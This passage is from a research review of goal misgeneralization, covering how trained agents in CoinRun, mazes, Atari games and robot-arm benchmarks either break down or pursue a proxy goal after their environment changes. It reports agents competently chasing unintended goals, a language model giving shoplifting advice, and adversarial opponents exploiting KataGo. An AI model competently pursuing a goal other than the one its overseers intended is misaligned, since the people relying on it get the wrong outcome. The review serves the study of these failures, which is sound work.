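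Some of the changes aren't simplifications. In one version of River Raid, shooting a fuel depot loses the player 80 points instead of earning 20, and a frozen agent that had learned to shoot depots can't unlearn it. In Bank Heist, the added police cars give chase from the start, and all the pixel-based agents fell to 0. Blüml and colleagues separate the changes they designed as simplifications from those where they expected little or no improvement, and they acknowledge that the drops are hard to interpret without a common scale of difficulty.

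In Freeway, PPO's performance depended heavily on how the game was changed. It made 31 crossings in the original game and about 8 when the researchers stopped all the cars and moved some of them to set positions. In another version, whose name suggests that the cars stop at the edge of the screen, it made 39. Perhaps the agent had learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which works in moving traffic but would leave it waiting indefinitely for a parked car.

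The drops show that these agents' skills were narrower than their scores suggested. In Pong, there is also good evidence that the agent relied on the wrong cue, because changing the opponent's movement broke a specific link between that movement and the ball. For most of the other games, we have only the score. A lower score could come from relying on a shortcut, unfamiliar visuals, a skill the agent never learned, or a source of points that has disappeared. It could also come from proxy pursuit, since an agent that runs past the coin also scores badly.

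### Memorized mazes and levels

Most Atari games give an agent little variety to learn from, which encourages memorization. In the 2025 test of Ms. Pac-Man, PPO scored 7,225 in the original game and 357 in a version with a different layout, where random play scored about 200. Delfosse and colleagues had already concluded from a similar drop that their agents were following a memorized pattern.

Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced the game CoinRun to study this problem in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained agents on different numbers of fixed levels. Agents that trained on few levels did well on those levels and much worse on new ones, and the gap narrowed as the number of levels grew. If the agents that later ran past the coin had trained on only a handful of levels, they might well have died or got stuck before the coin's position mattered.

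### What a network does far from its training data

A network always outputs something, however strange the input. One might expect the output to be arbitrary, but Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards a single constant answer. This was close to the best answer that the network could have given without looking at the input at all:

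c* = argmin over c of E[loss(c, y)]

Here y is the correct answer to a training example, E is the average over the training set, and the loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. If the loss is squared error, c* is the average of the correct answers. For a network that assigns probabilities to categories, c* gives each category a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

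One of their experiments makes this concrete. A network looks at a picture that belongs to one of ten equally common categories. It can name a category, which earns +1 if correct and −4 if wrong, or it can abstain and get 0. The network learns to predict the reward for each option, and the system takes the option with the highest prediction. Someone who named the same category every time, without looking, would be right one time in ten and would average

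0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for each category and 0 for abstaining. As Kang and colleagues added more noise to the pictures, the predictions moved towards these values and the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right category, kept guessing because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data.

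Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how signals pass through the network's layers. Training tunes each layer to the patterns that the training data produce. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. In trained networks, these constants together produced an output close to c*.

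A simplified version of the example shows that a little shrinkage can change a decision. Suppose the network's prediction for the correct category is a constant −3.5 plus a signal from the picture. On a clear picture the signal is 4.5, so the prediction is +1, which is correct. If only a fraction s of the signal survives, the prediction is −3.5 + 4.5s. Once s is less than about 0.78, meaning just over a fifth of the signal is lost, the prediction falls below the value of 0 for abstaining, and the system no longer chooses the correct category.

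The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text, three kinds of loss and several types of network. In the text dataset, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had classified wrongly, so less confident outputs are less surprising there. But when they altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved further from the constant. A network that estimated ages from photographs drifted as expected when the pictures were blurred, but with speckled noise it predicted higher and higher ages. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

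### What this would mean for a policy

Kang and colleagues did not test RL agents and left that to future work. If the pattern carries over, an agent's behavior would depend on how it turns outputs into actions. DQN estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose its average estimates in Pong were 0.30 for moving up, 0.29 for moving down and 0.28 for staying put. On a screen strange enough to push the outputs to those averages, it would move up every time and end with its paddle at the top. A policy that picks actions at random according to its output probabilities would jitter up and down. Both agents would have broken down, because neither would be responding to the ball. MEDAL-ADR got stuck near the top of its map when its view was upside down, which looks similar but could have other causes.

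The trained agents in CoinRun can't have drifted towards a constant, because they went on dodging enemies and clearing obstacles, which required responding to the screen. An agent that ignored the screen would also seem to be heading for the end of the level, since its best strategy would be to keep moving and jumping to the right.

It doesn't explain Pong well either. Every object in the altered game looks the same as before, and the opponent's paddle is still a strong, familiar signal, but it now indicates the wrong height. The network that mistook noise for wrinkles is a closer parallel. An agent can therefore break down because the signal it relies on has faded or because that signal is still strong but misleading. We would expect the agent to fall back on a default action only in the first case.

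The best-known example of a skilled program failing on misleading positions comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it regularly defeated KataGo by steering the game into unusual positions where KataGo failed to protect a large ring of its own stones. Later training against this weakness helped with known attacks, but researchers could still train new opponents that won.

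KataGo seems to have misjudged which stones were safe in these games, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing a proxy. It played as well as ever in ordinary positions, so breakdown can be confined to a narrow set of situations that an evaluation on normal games would be very unlikely to include.

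## How can one tell proxy pursuit from breakdown?

An agent that runs past the coin and an agent that dies in the lava both score 0. To tell them apart, we have to look at what each one did, and researchers have proposed several formal ways to do that. We can test these on three simple cases: an agent that heads for the old corner of a maze, an agent that is stuck, and a script that always moves right, which is a useful check because we know it has no goal.

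### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by the goals they seem to have. A falling stone is easiest to predict from physics. A network that plays Go well is hard to predict from its long list of weights but easy to predict from the goal of winning, even if it only reacts to the board.

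They turn this idea into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs directly to actions, while an "agent", in their sense, picks the actions that best serve some goal. An observer works out how probable the recorded behavior would be under each kind of explanation, and Bayes' rule converts the two probabilities into odds. Langosco and colleagues adopted this method for their formal definition. For a path τ, the record of one run, they write

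p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here R is a possible goal, expressed as a reward function, and d is a possible device. The weight η is how plausible the observer considers each goal or device before seeing the path. Both sums are weighted averages, so a goal that fits the path perfectly adds little if it was one of a million candidates.

By one definition, an agent is pursuing a proxy if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its paths there. The most likely goal R is then the one with the largest product p(τ | R) η(R).

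Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with four possible moves, using generated paths that imitate each failure rather than a trained network. For proxy pursuit, the path took the shortest route to a fixed square even though the goal had moved. For breakdown, the path wandered at random for 50 steps. If it crossed the one route that the imaginary policy had memorized, it followed that route to the end instead.

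The observer gave equal weight to every accessible square as a possible goal and allowed the agent to make mistakes at any rate from never to always. The devices' only input was the kind of square ahead of them, in the direction of their last move.

The probabilities are tiny, so the results are negative logarithms, and a smaller number means a better explanation. The proxy-pursuing path scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. If the observer starts with even odds, the odds in favor of an agent become

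p_agt / p_dev = e^(30 − 14.1) = e^15.9 ≈ 8 million to one.

The broken path scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device. That difference of 3 gives odds of e^3, or about 20 to one, in favor of a device, and a 4.7% probability of an agent. Langosco and colleagues report 6.7%. Rounding explains the gap, since an unrounded difference of 2.6 would produce their figure.

On the broken path, the device explanation scores better than the agent explanation but no better than blind guessing, which gives each of the four moves a 25% chance and scores 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69.3. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result with 100 random steps, which scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent, compared with 138.6 for blind guessing. A "device" verdict can therefore mean that a simple reflex explains the behavior or that nothing does.

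The method tolerates inefficient paths. One path took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the method still classified it as an agent. It is less reliable when an agent changes goals. A path that headed for one balloon and then turned to another was classified as a device until the method allowed for agents that switch goals. Langosco and colleagues left that allowance out, which didn't matter for their single-goal paths but could matter for an agent that alternates between keys and chests.

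### The stuck agent and the script

We can apply the same formulas by hand to the other two cases. Suppose the grid is open, all 400 squares are possible goals, and a device responds to the square ahead and its own last move, as in the original experiments. If a path repeats one action n times in the same circumstances, then

p_dev = 6 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

If that action was the only best one for reaching or staying on a particular square, then

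p_agt ≈ 1 / (400 (n + 1)).

The table puts the results beside the two paths that Langosco and colleagues scored.

| Path | −ln p_agt | −ln p_dev | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the old goal | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 for an agent |
| Random wandering | 72 | 69 | 20 to 1 for a device |
| Stuck: pushing against a wall for 50 steps | 9.9 | 10.1 | about even |
| Script: moving right across the grid, 19 steps | 9.0 | 7.3 | 5 to 1 for a device |
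| The same script after 31 more steps against the right-hand wall | 9.9 | 16.0 | 450 to 1 for an agent |

Whether the stuck agent looks goal-directed depends on which goals the observer considers. Here the odds are about even between a goal-directed agent and a device, because the list of goals includes the square where the stuck agent is standing, and pushing against the wall is the best way to stay there. Orseau and colleagues used only four goals, each a colored balloon. If the observer considered only four balloons elsewhere in the grid, the same 50 steps would favor a device by more than a trillion to one.

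The script comes out as an agent because the device formula treats each combination of last move and square ahead as a separate response, so "always move right" counts as two coincidences, one for empty squares and one for walls. Orseau and colleagues also describe a weighting of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the device's description in bits. That would make the script one of the most likely devices. But a program that plans routes to a goal also counts as a device under that weighting, and describing the planner adds a fixed number of bits, so the evidence for an agent could never grow beyond a certain limit. The weighting also can't be computed exactly.

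Testing in many different mazes would help more than refining the prior. The script stops at the first wall to its right, which is in a different place each time, so one rule explains all its runs but no single goal does. The corner-seeking agent ends up in the same place in every maze, even though its moves differ. The definition by Langosco and colleagues doesn't fully capture this difference because it scores each path separately, so a different goal can explain each run. Requiring one goal or one rule to explain all the runs together would distinguish the script from an agent pursuing a goal.

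This calculation is infeasible in a game like CoinRun, because the observer has to know the best action for every candidate goal in every situation, including every level layout and every position of the enemies. Langosco and colleagues mention that one could train an RL agent on each candidate reward and see how probable the observed path is for that agent. Each of their agents took 30 hours to train, so 400 candidates would take 500 days on one graphics processor. They acknowledge that this is intractable and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. They judged their own coin, cheese and keys experiments by watching the agents and counting outcomes.

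### Could the agent have done the intended task?

An agent can satisfy that definition even if it can't do the intended task. Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability. They count a failure as proxy pursuit only if the agent has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal in the new setting but achieves a different goal instead.

They provisionally call a model capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a little extra training or, for a language model, a better prompt. In their flight-booking example, tuning means changing the assistant's three weights by hand. By this definition, the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because none of its features counts those.

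MEDAL-ADR, the agent that follows a misleading partner from sphere to sphere, may meet one definition but not the other. It moves skilfully towards its partner and scores badly, which should be enough to meet Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that a little tuning would get the agent to find the right order without a reliable partner. If the agent would have to learn exploration from scratch, it would not meet their definition, even though it is their leading example.

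The CoinRun agent is probably safer. Even if its network has to learn to detect the coin, the agent can already run, jump and dodge, so tuning it should be much quicker than training from scratch.

The stuck agent causes the opposite problem. If a little training would teach MEDAL-ADR to cope with an upside-down view, it would count as capable in the upside-down world. It doesn't visit the spheres there, but it perfectly performs the task "stay near the top of the map". A literal reading of the definition would therefore classify this as proxy pursuit.

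Shah and colleagues avoid this by choosing examples in which the model clearly remains capable and scores near-optimally on some non-trivial task. That gives the sensible answer, although someone still has to judge which tasks are trivial. The script is easier to rule out because it has nothing to tune.

Their definition also covers systems that don't use RL. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't apply here because it requires a policy trained on a reward.

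### How well does a goal predict the behavior?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. It measures how much better an observer can predict the agent's actions by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The observer's model gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and β reflects how reliably the mouse pursues it. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts the right move with probability 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's moves, minus the same quantity for random guessing:

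(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its moves just as well.

A mouse that always goes right scores 0 for the goal of getting the cheese and 0.69 for the goal of being on the right. These scores correctly show what it does instead of seeking cheese, but a skilled corner-seeker and a mindless script would get the same scores here. An agent stuck against a wall would likewise score highly for the goal of staying where it is, while one that wandered at random would score close to 0 for every goal.

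MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the observer considers goals that concern the agent's own actions. They say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore not be very insightful.

They also tested the measure in CliffWorld, a small grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. They scored policies against the true reward and against whichever reward function best fitted the behavior. Noise alone can apparently produce a low score for the true reward and a high one for the fitted reward, so this pattern does not by itself show that a policy is pursuing a proxy. A policy that aimed at the true reward but moved at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 on the true reward and 26.1 on the fitted one.

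Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to three, the best policy's score on the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies would reach the target. Likewise, reaching the right-hand end of a nearly empty level is little evidence that an agent is pursuing that proxy, but the evidence is stronger if the agent had to get past enemies and pits.

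An observer has to calculate the scores in a situation where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended objective lead to different behavior, since otherwise both get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing an agent's environment and observing its behavior could separate its real goals from those that merely correlate with them, but they leave this to future work. They also prove that when an agent aims at a distant result and influences it only through certain intermediate conditions, its score for those conditions is at least as high as its score for the result. A high score for an intermediate step is therefore weak evidence that the step is the agent's final aim.

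The measure is currently used for small problems. It requires running different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites both this measure and the agents-and-devices test, along with newer work such as *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models* (2025).

### Does the agent become unsure?

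An agent's uncertainty might be a simpler signal. If the agent became unsure whenever it met something unfamiliar, it could stop or ask for help before it went wrong. Trinh and colleagues tested this by letting their CoinRun agent hand over single actions to the expert agent.

They tried five measures of uncertainty. Four used the probability, or the raw score behind it, of either the agent's likeliest action or the action it chose. The fifth was the entropy of the action probabilities,

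H = −Σ_a π(a | s) ln π(a | s),

which is 0 when the agent is certain of its action and highest when all actions are equally likely. They set the thresholds by running the agent on ordinary levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent would have asked for help on 20% of the steps there.

On the levels with moved coins, the agent again asked for help on very close to 20% of steps, and the other thresholds also produced rates equally close to their targets. Its overall uncertainty had barely changed. The expert's help also affected which situations the agent reached, so these rates don't measure the agent alone. The agent's uncertainty rose mainly after the mistake, once it had reached the far right wall.

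Asking for help still improved the agent's results with all five measures, even when it asked rarely. But an agent that asked at random moments did significantly better with the same number of requests. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests come earlier in the level, when the expert can still steer the agent to the coin.

They also trained an anomaly detector on ordinary levels, using either the game image or the network's internal features, and had it call the expert whenever an input looked unusual. This worked better than using the agent's own uncertainty, especially with the internal features, but no better than calling the expert at random. The detector that used internal features called throughout the level, and they found no correlation between its calls and the appearance of the coin.

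An agent pursuing a proxy can look confident because its action probabilities depend only on the features its network extracts from the screen. If two screens differ only in where the coin is, and the network extracts the same features from both, each action has the same probability on both screens, and all five measures stay the same. Moving right was also the correct choice in nearly every similar situation during training, so training gave the agent no reason to be uncertain about it. The agent's uncertainty is about which action to take, and moving the coin doesn't increase that uncertainty if the policy ignores coins.

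Confidence doesn't rule out breakdown, though. An agent whose input signals have faded may become less sure, but one that relies on a misleading cue, like the Pong agents, could be confident and still miss the ball. Uncertainty can help show when an agent is off-distribution, but not whether it is breaking down or pursuing a proxy.

### What a study should report

For others to classify an agent's failures, researchers should report:

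- How often the agent reached the intended goal, reached the proxy, died, got stuck or ran out of time, all counted on the same altered levels, with the number of runs and of separately trained agents.
- The agent's score on ordinary levels, and what a scripted baseline or an agent that can't see the intended object gets on the altered ones.
- A score for the suspected proxy, preferably chosen before the test, on levels where reaching it takes skill and a fixed sequence of moves would fail.
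- Whether the altered task is learnable, and how quickly the tested agent learns it compared with a new one.
- For any formal measure of goals, which goals and devices the researchers considered, and whether the verdict survives a different choice.
- If they measure uncertainty, whether it rises before or after the agent passes the intended object.

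## How often does proxy pursuit occur?

Researchers moved the coin and the cheese, and changed the number of keys, because they hoped to produce proxy pursuit. Their success shows that it happens, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples are weak evidence of how likely it is, because they designed many of them to display it. They made three of their five main examples themselves and found the other two "in the wild". One of those two is a language model that gave advice on shoplifting. They call it only a possible example, because the people who rated its answers in training may have preferred helpful answers even when the questions were harmful.

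### What a rate would need

To calculate the rate of proxy pursuit, we would need a population of agents, a population of changes to the environment chosen without regard to the outcome, and a rule for classifying failures. Ten training runs of one network on one game are a poor substitute for a population of agents, because they show how much chance affects training but not how other networks would behave in other games.

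Choosing the changes is harder. Shah and colleagues suggest taking features that stayed fixed throughout training, varying them at test time and estimating what fraction lead to proxy pursuit. In CoinRun, one could move the coin, start the agent on the right or change the strength of gravity. Suppose a team picked 20 fixed features at random and found proxy pursuit with three of them. Its estimate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. If the team found no cases, it still couldn't rule out a rate of 14%, since a rate that high would produce no cases in 20 about one time in twenty.

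The list of fixed features also has no natural end. Shah and colleagues' examples include the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries. Counting each possible position of the coin separately, instead of counting position as one feature, would change the fraction. To make the fraction useful, the team would have to weight each change by how likely the agent is to encounter it.

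An agent can pursue a proxy only partly, and whether that counts as proxy pursuit depends on where we draw the line. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid games, an agent earns a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, agents often destroy all the monsters early on, after which shields are useless. This agent collected some apples, but it continued to collect more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present.

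The rate also depends on whether we count agents or runs. The CoinRun agent that Armstrong and colleagues retested missed the coin in 40.87% of levels, so at most that share of its runs were failures caused by proxy pursuit. But it was probably heading to the right in the other levels too, so if we count agents, the rate in that experiment is one out of one.

### How demonstrations and benchmarks mislead

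Suppose an agent keeps its skills in a share c of its runs after a change. Of those runs, suppose it fails by pursuing a proxy in a share m and reaches the intended objective in the rest. Then

breakdown = 1 − c

proxy pursuit = c × m

success = c × (1 − m).

A demonstration such as the moved coin makes both c and m high. Shah and colleagues chose only examples in which the model kept its skills but used them for the wrong task. That is a sensible way to illustrate proxy pursuit, but the examples would all show it whether its true rate was 1% or 90%. Some failed attempts to demonstrate proxy pursuit have probably also gone unpublished.

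Robustness benchmarks have the opposite problem. Their designers often change colors, camera angles or the way things move, which can destroy the skills an agent would need to pursue anything. The benchmarks also usually report success rates or scores, which don't separate the two failures. If the success rate is 38%, the agent may have broken down in all the other runs (c = 0.38, m = 0), pursued a proxy in all of them (c = 1, m = 0.62), or done some of each.

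Breakdown can also hide a proxy that the agent would otherwise pursue. With m fixed at one half, raising c from 0.2 to 0.8 increases proxy pursuit from 10% of runs to 40%. Success rises by the same amount, so a higher score doesn't mean proxy pursuit is rarer.

### Robots that repeat what they learned

Some of the most systematic recent tests involve robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without a reward, so only Shah and colleagues' definition of proxy pursuit covers them.

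Developers commonly test the models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with tiny changes in where the objects start. They made larger changes and ran three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, for 50 episodes per task. The models succeed more than 90% of the time on the original benchmark, but success fell to nearly zero in most cases when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks with moved objects.

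Success depended heavily on how far objects were moved. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 kept succeeding up to about 0.4. A benchmark that moved everything by 0.3 units would therefore rank π0.5 above the other two, but at 0.5 units all three would fail.

Zhou and colleagues also give examples of what the robots did, but don't count how often each behavior occurred. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup and told a robot to put the dressing in a basket, it grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. It also carried out the original task when the instruction was a string of random letters.

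Grasping the soup looks like competent pursuit of whatever object is in the usual place. Grasping the air is harder to classify because a robot arm, unlike the mouse in the maze, could reach the old position by replaying a memorized movement. Zhou and colleagues found that the arm's path hardly changed, which is at least as consistent with replaying a movement as with pursuing a goal.

A better test would put another object where the target used to be, so that going to the old position has a visible result. *APT* (2026), which uses LIBERO-PRO to test a new training method, describes the position test as swapping the objects' positions while keeping the same instruction. Such a swap can distinguish proxy pursuit from breakdown, but a success rate doesn't show whether the robot picked up the wrong object or none.

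Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change, which they chose after reviewing earlier benchmarks. Four of the models are versions of OpenVLA, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The ten models' average success rate fell from 90.6% on the original tasks to 30.5% when the arm started in a different pose and to 28.5% when the camera moved.

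Breakdown probably explains most of these two drops. The target is still the usual object in its usual place, so a robot pursuing either of those proxies would complete the task if it kept its skills. The robot could be pursuing some other proxy, but the simpler explanation is that it can't adjust its movements to a new starting pose.

Rewording the instructions reduced success by 25.3 points on average, and by only 15.6 for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the improved versions of OpenVLA. A small drop doesn't necessarily show a good understanding of language, because the new wording asks for the same task and a robot that ignored the instruction altogether would lose nothing. Fei and colleagues suspected that this was happening, so they removed the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks and got much worse only on the longest ones.

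Fei and colleagues then asked for a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped to nearly zero, and in individual runs the robots tended to carry out the original task. This is the best evidence of proxy pursuit in the robot tests, since the robot kept its skill and applied it to the wrong object. However, they chose this group of tasks because the problem had seemed most pronounced there, and they didn't report how often the robots carried out the original task.

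One of the ten models, RIPT-VLA, was trained further with RL. On the finished benchmark of 10,030 tasks, it succeeded 68.4% of the time, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. RL on the original tasks would not necessarily teach a robot to use its instructions, because if each scene always comes with the same request, a robot that ignores the words earns the same reward as one that follows them. But one model is too few to compare RL with imitation, and the overall score doesn't distinguish breaking down from competently pursuing a proxy.

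Two tests from 2026 come closer to the kind of count we need. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) recorded which object a real robot was told to get and which one it went for. In one example with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, π0.5 was told to pick up the Fanta in each of ten trials. It went for the Fanta nine times, succeeding in six, and picked up the Coke once. That gives three failures of skill and one competent error, although fumbling a can is a mild breakdown. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of competent errors runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

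*InstructMove* (2026) kept 100 simulated scenes fixed and changed only the instruction. When the instruction was just "object", π0.5 reached for something every time and lifted something in 66 scenes. I wouldn't count these as failures, since any object satisfies that instruction. The model also often grasped something when there was no valid target. But it could switch to a different object when the instruction named one, so it was not ignoring language completely, unlike the robots that repeated the original task.

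### What each study counted

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to choosing changes without regard to the outcome. They tested 298 maze agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object, if either, the agent reached first. But if an agent was trained to reach one object, that object appears in only 23 of the pairs, so the agent's choice in the other 253 can't be scored as right or wrong.

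The table lists this study alongside the others. A dash means there is no usable share of runs in the changed setting.

| Study | Purpose or choice of the change | Agents and test settings | Breakdown | Proxy pursuit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | Separate the coin from the end of the level | Several training runs, moved coins | — (counted on training levels) | — (shown in a chart) | Invisible coin |
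| Langosco and colleagues, line or gem | Separate color from shape | One agent, 102 runs | Occasional | 89% chose the gem | — |
| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun | Separate the coin from the end of the level | Ten training runs, 1,000 episodes each | — | — | Invisible coin, nearly the same reward |
| Shah and colleagues, MEDAL-ADR | Separate the partner's path from the correct order | One agent, 100 seeds per partner | — | — | Random policy, which scored higher |
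| Armstrong and colleagues, CoinRun | Separate the coin from the end of the level | One agent, 50,000 levels | — | At most 40.87%, including deaths | Script missed 44.50% |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, corner maze | Separate the cheese from the corner | Several training mixtures | — | — (high score for reaching the corner) | Agents trained on moved cheese |
| Blüml and colleagues, Atari | Mostly changes that people should find easy | Six algorithms, 17 games | — | — | Random play and people |
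| Zhou and colleagues, robots | Vary objects, positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings | Three models, 50 episodes per task | — | — | Original tasks |
| Fei and colleagues, robots | Seven kinds of change | Ten models, 10,030 tasks | — | — | Original tasks |
| *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fanta example | Name one of several visible cans | One model, 10 trials | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | — |
| *InstructMove*, robots | Change only the instruction | One model, 100 scenes | — | — | Original instruction |
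| Brown and Young, mazes | Every pair of 24 objects | 298 agents, 276 pairs, 100 episodes per pair | — (recorded as reaching neither object) | — (most pairs contain no trained goal) | — |

The 89% comes from an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded a mouse for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They left out runs in which it had to cross the line to get to the gem. Choosing the gem is proxy pursuit if the reward was meant for lines, but correct if it was meant for yellow things. The training reward fits both readings, so the same 102 runs could give a proxy-pursuit rate of 89% or roughly 11%.

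### What range does the evidence allow?

The measured rates of proxy pursuit range from one run in ten for the robot to 89% for the mouse, with the CoinRun agent below 41%. Each figure comes from a single trained model and a single kind of change. Their average would depend mainly on which experiments people happened to run.

The range of possible rates is even wider for changes that weren't chosen to expose a proxy. The rate can't be zero, because the MEDAL-ADR team came across proxy pursuit without trying to produce it. When a robot's success falls to nearly zero and we have only the score, almost every failure could be proxy pursuit. But breakdown alone probably explains most failures after changes to the arm's pose or the camera, which suggests that the true rate is often much lower.

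These small game-playing agents usually pursue a proxy when it coincided with reward in every training level and a change then separates the two but leaves the agent's skills intact. Four groups found this in CoinRun, and two found it in mazes where the cheese was in a corner during training. We can't estimate a percentage for agents in general without knowing how often such changes occur outside experiments and how often agents' skills survive them, both of which depend on where people use the agents. A team that knows where its agent will work could list the changes it expects, test them all and classify every failure, but the resulting rate would apply only to that agent in that setting.

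## Which training conditions make proxy pursuit likely?

According to Langosco and colleagues, proxy pursuit requires two conditions. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with reward in training but not in the new setting.

The first condition is needed because agents that train on few levels tend to memorize them. The second holds because an agent that earned high reward in training must have been bringing about some outcome that correlated with reward there. If it competently brings about the same outcome in the new setting but scores badly, that outcome must no longer correlate with reward.

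The first condition holds less strictly than the second. A memorized sequence fails only if the change disrupts it. An agent trained on a single CoinRun level could replay the same jumps after someone moved the coin and still reach the right-hand wall. The robots that grasped at air may have been doing something similar. Such behavior looks like proxy pursuit, but the agent has no skill that would carry over to a new layout.

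Even together, the two conditions don't guarantee proxy pursuit. The original CoinRun training met both, but a network that went to the coin would have earned just as much reward, so the outcome also depends on which behavior is easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to have an advantage if it is simpler than the intended objective, or if the agent encounters it more often than reward. They also point out that the two conditions rule out very little, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies.

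### The wrong kind of variety

More varied training can increase proxy pursuit if the proxy still coincides with the goal. Training a mouse on many more wall layouts, with the cheese always in the corner, would help it keep its skills after the cheese moves but wouldn't make it less inclined to head for the corner. Some runs that would have ended in breakdown would then end in proxy pursuit, even if the average score went up.

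Techniques that make an agent's skills more robust without correcting its goal could make outcomes worse, because the agent would use its better skills to pursue the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention this worry, which they take from a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues.

To prevent proxy pursuit, training has to vary how the proxy relates to the reward. The next question is how much variation an agent needs.

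### Moving the coin and the cheese during training

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, made the agents pursue the proxy far less often on the test levels, and doing so in more levels reduced proxy pursuit further.

It is surprising that ordinary training corrected the agent's behavior, because an agent pursuing the proxy would have missed so few coins in training. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent missed 40.87% of moved coins. At that rate, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the coins in training.

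Shah and colleagues instead spread the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. They call this mild diversity, and the coin did stay close to the end. But it was equally likely to be at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length, so it was away from the end in two thirds of the training levels, a much larger share than 2%.

The mouse was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese at a random spot within a region in the upper right corner of the maze and widened the region from size 1 to size 16. Training with wider regions improved the mouse's performance when the cheese could be anywhere. But the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising because the corner had become an imperfect guide to the cheese long before that.

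The layouts of the two games may explain the difference. In CoinRun, the policy "run right and take the coin when it comes into view" works when the coin is in the rightmost 20% of the level, and also for most other positions, because the agent has to cross the rest anyway. In the maze, "go to the corner, then look for the cheese nearby" works well when the cheese is in a small region around the corner, so widening that region a little doesn't penalize the policy. It fails when the cheese is far away, because the route to the corner may never pass it. If this is right, the distance over which training varies an object's position matters less than whether a policy partway between the proxy and the intended goal can still succeed.

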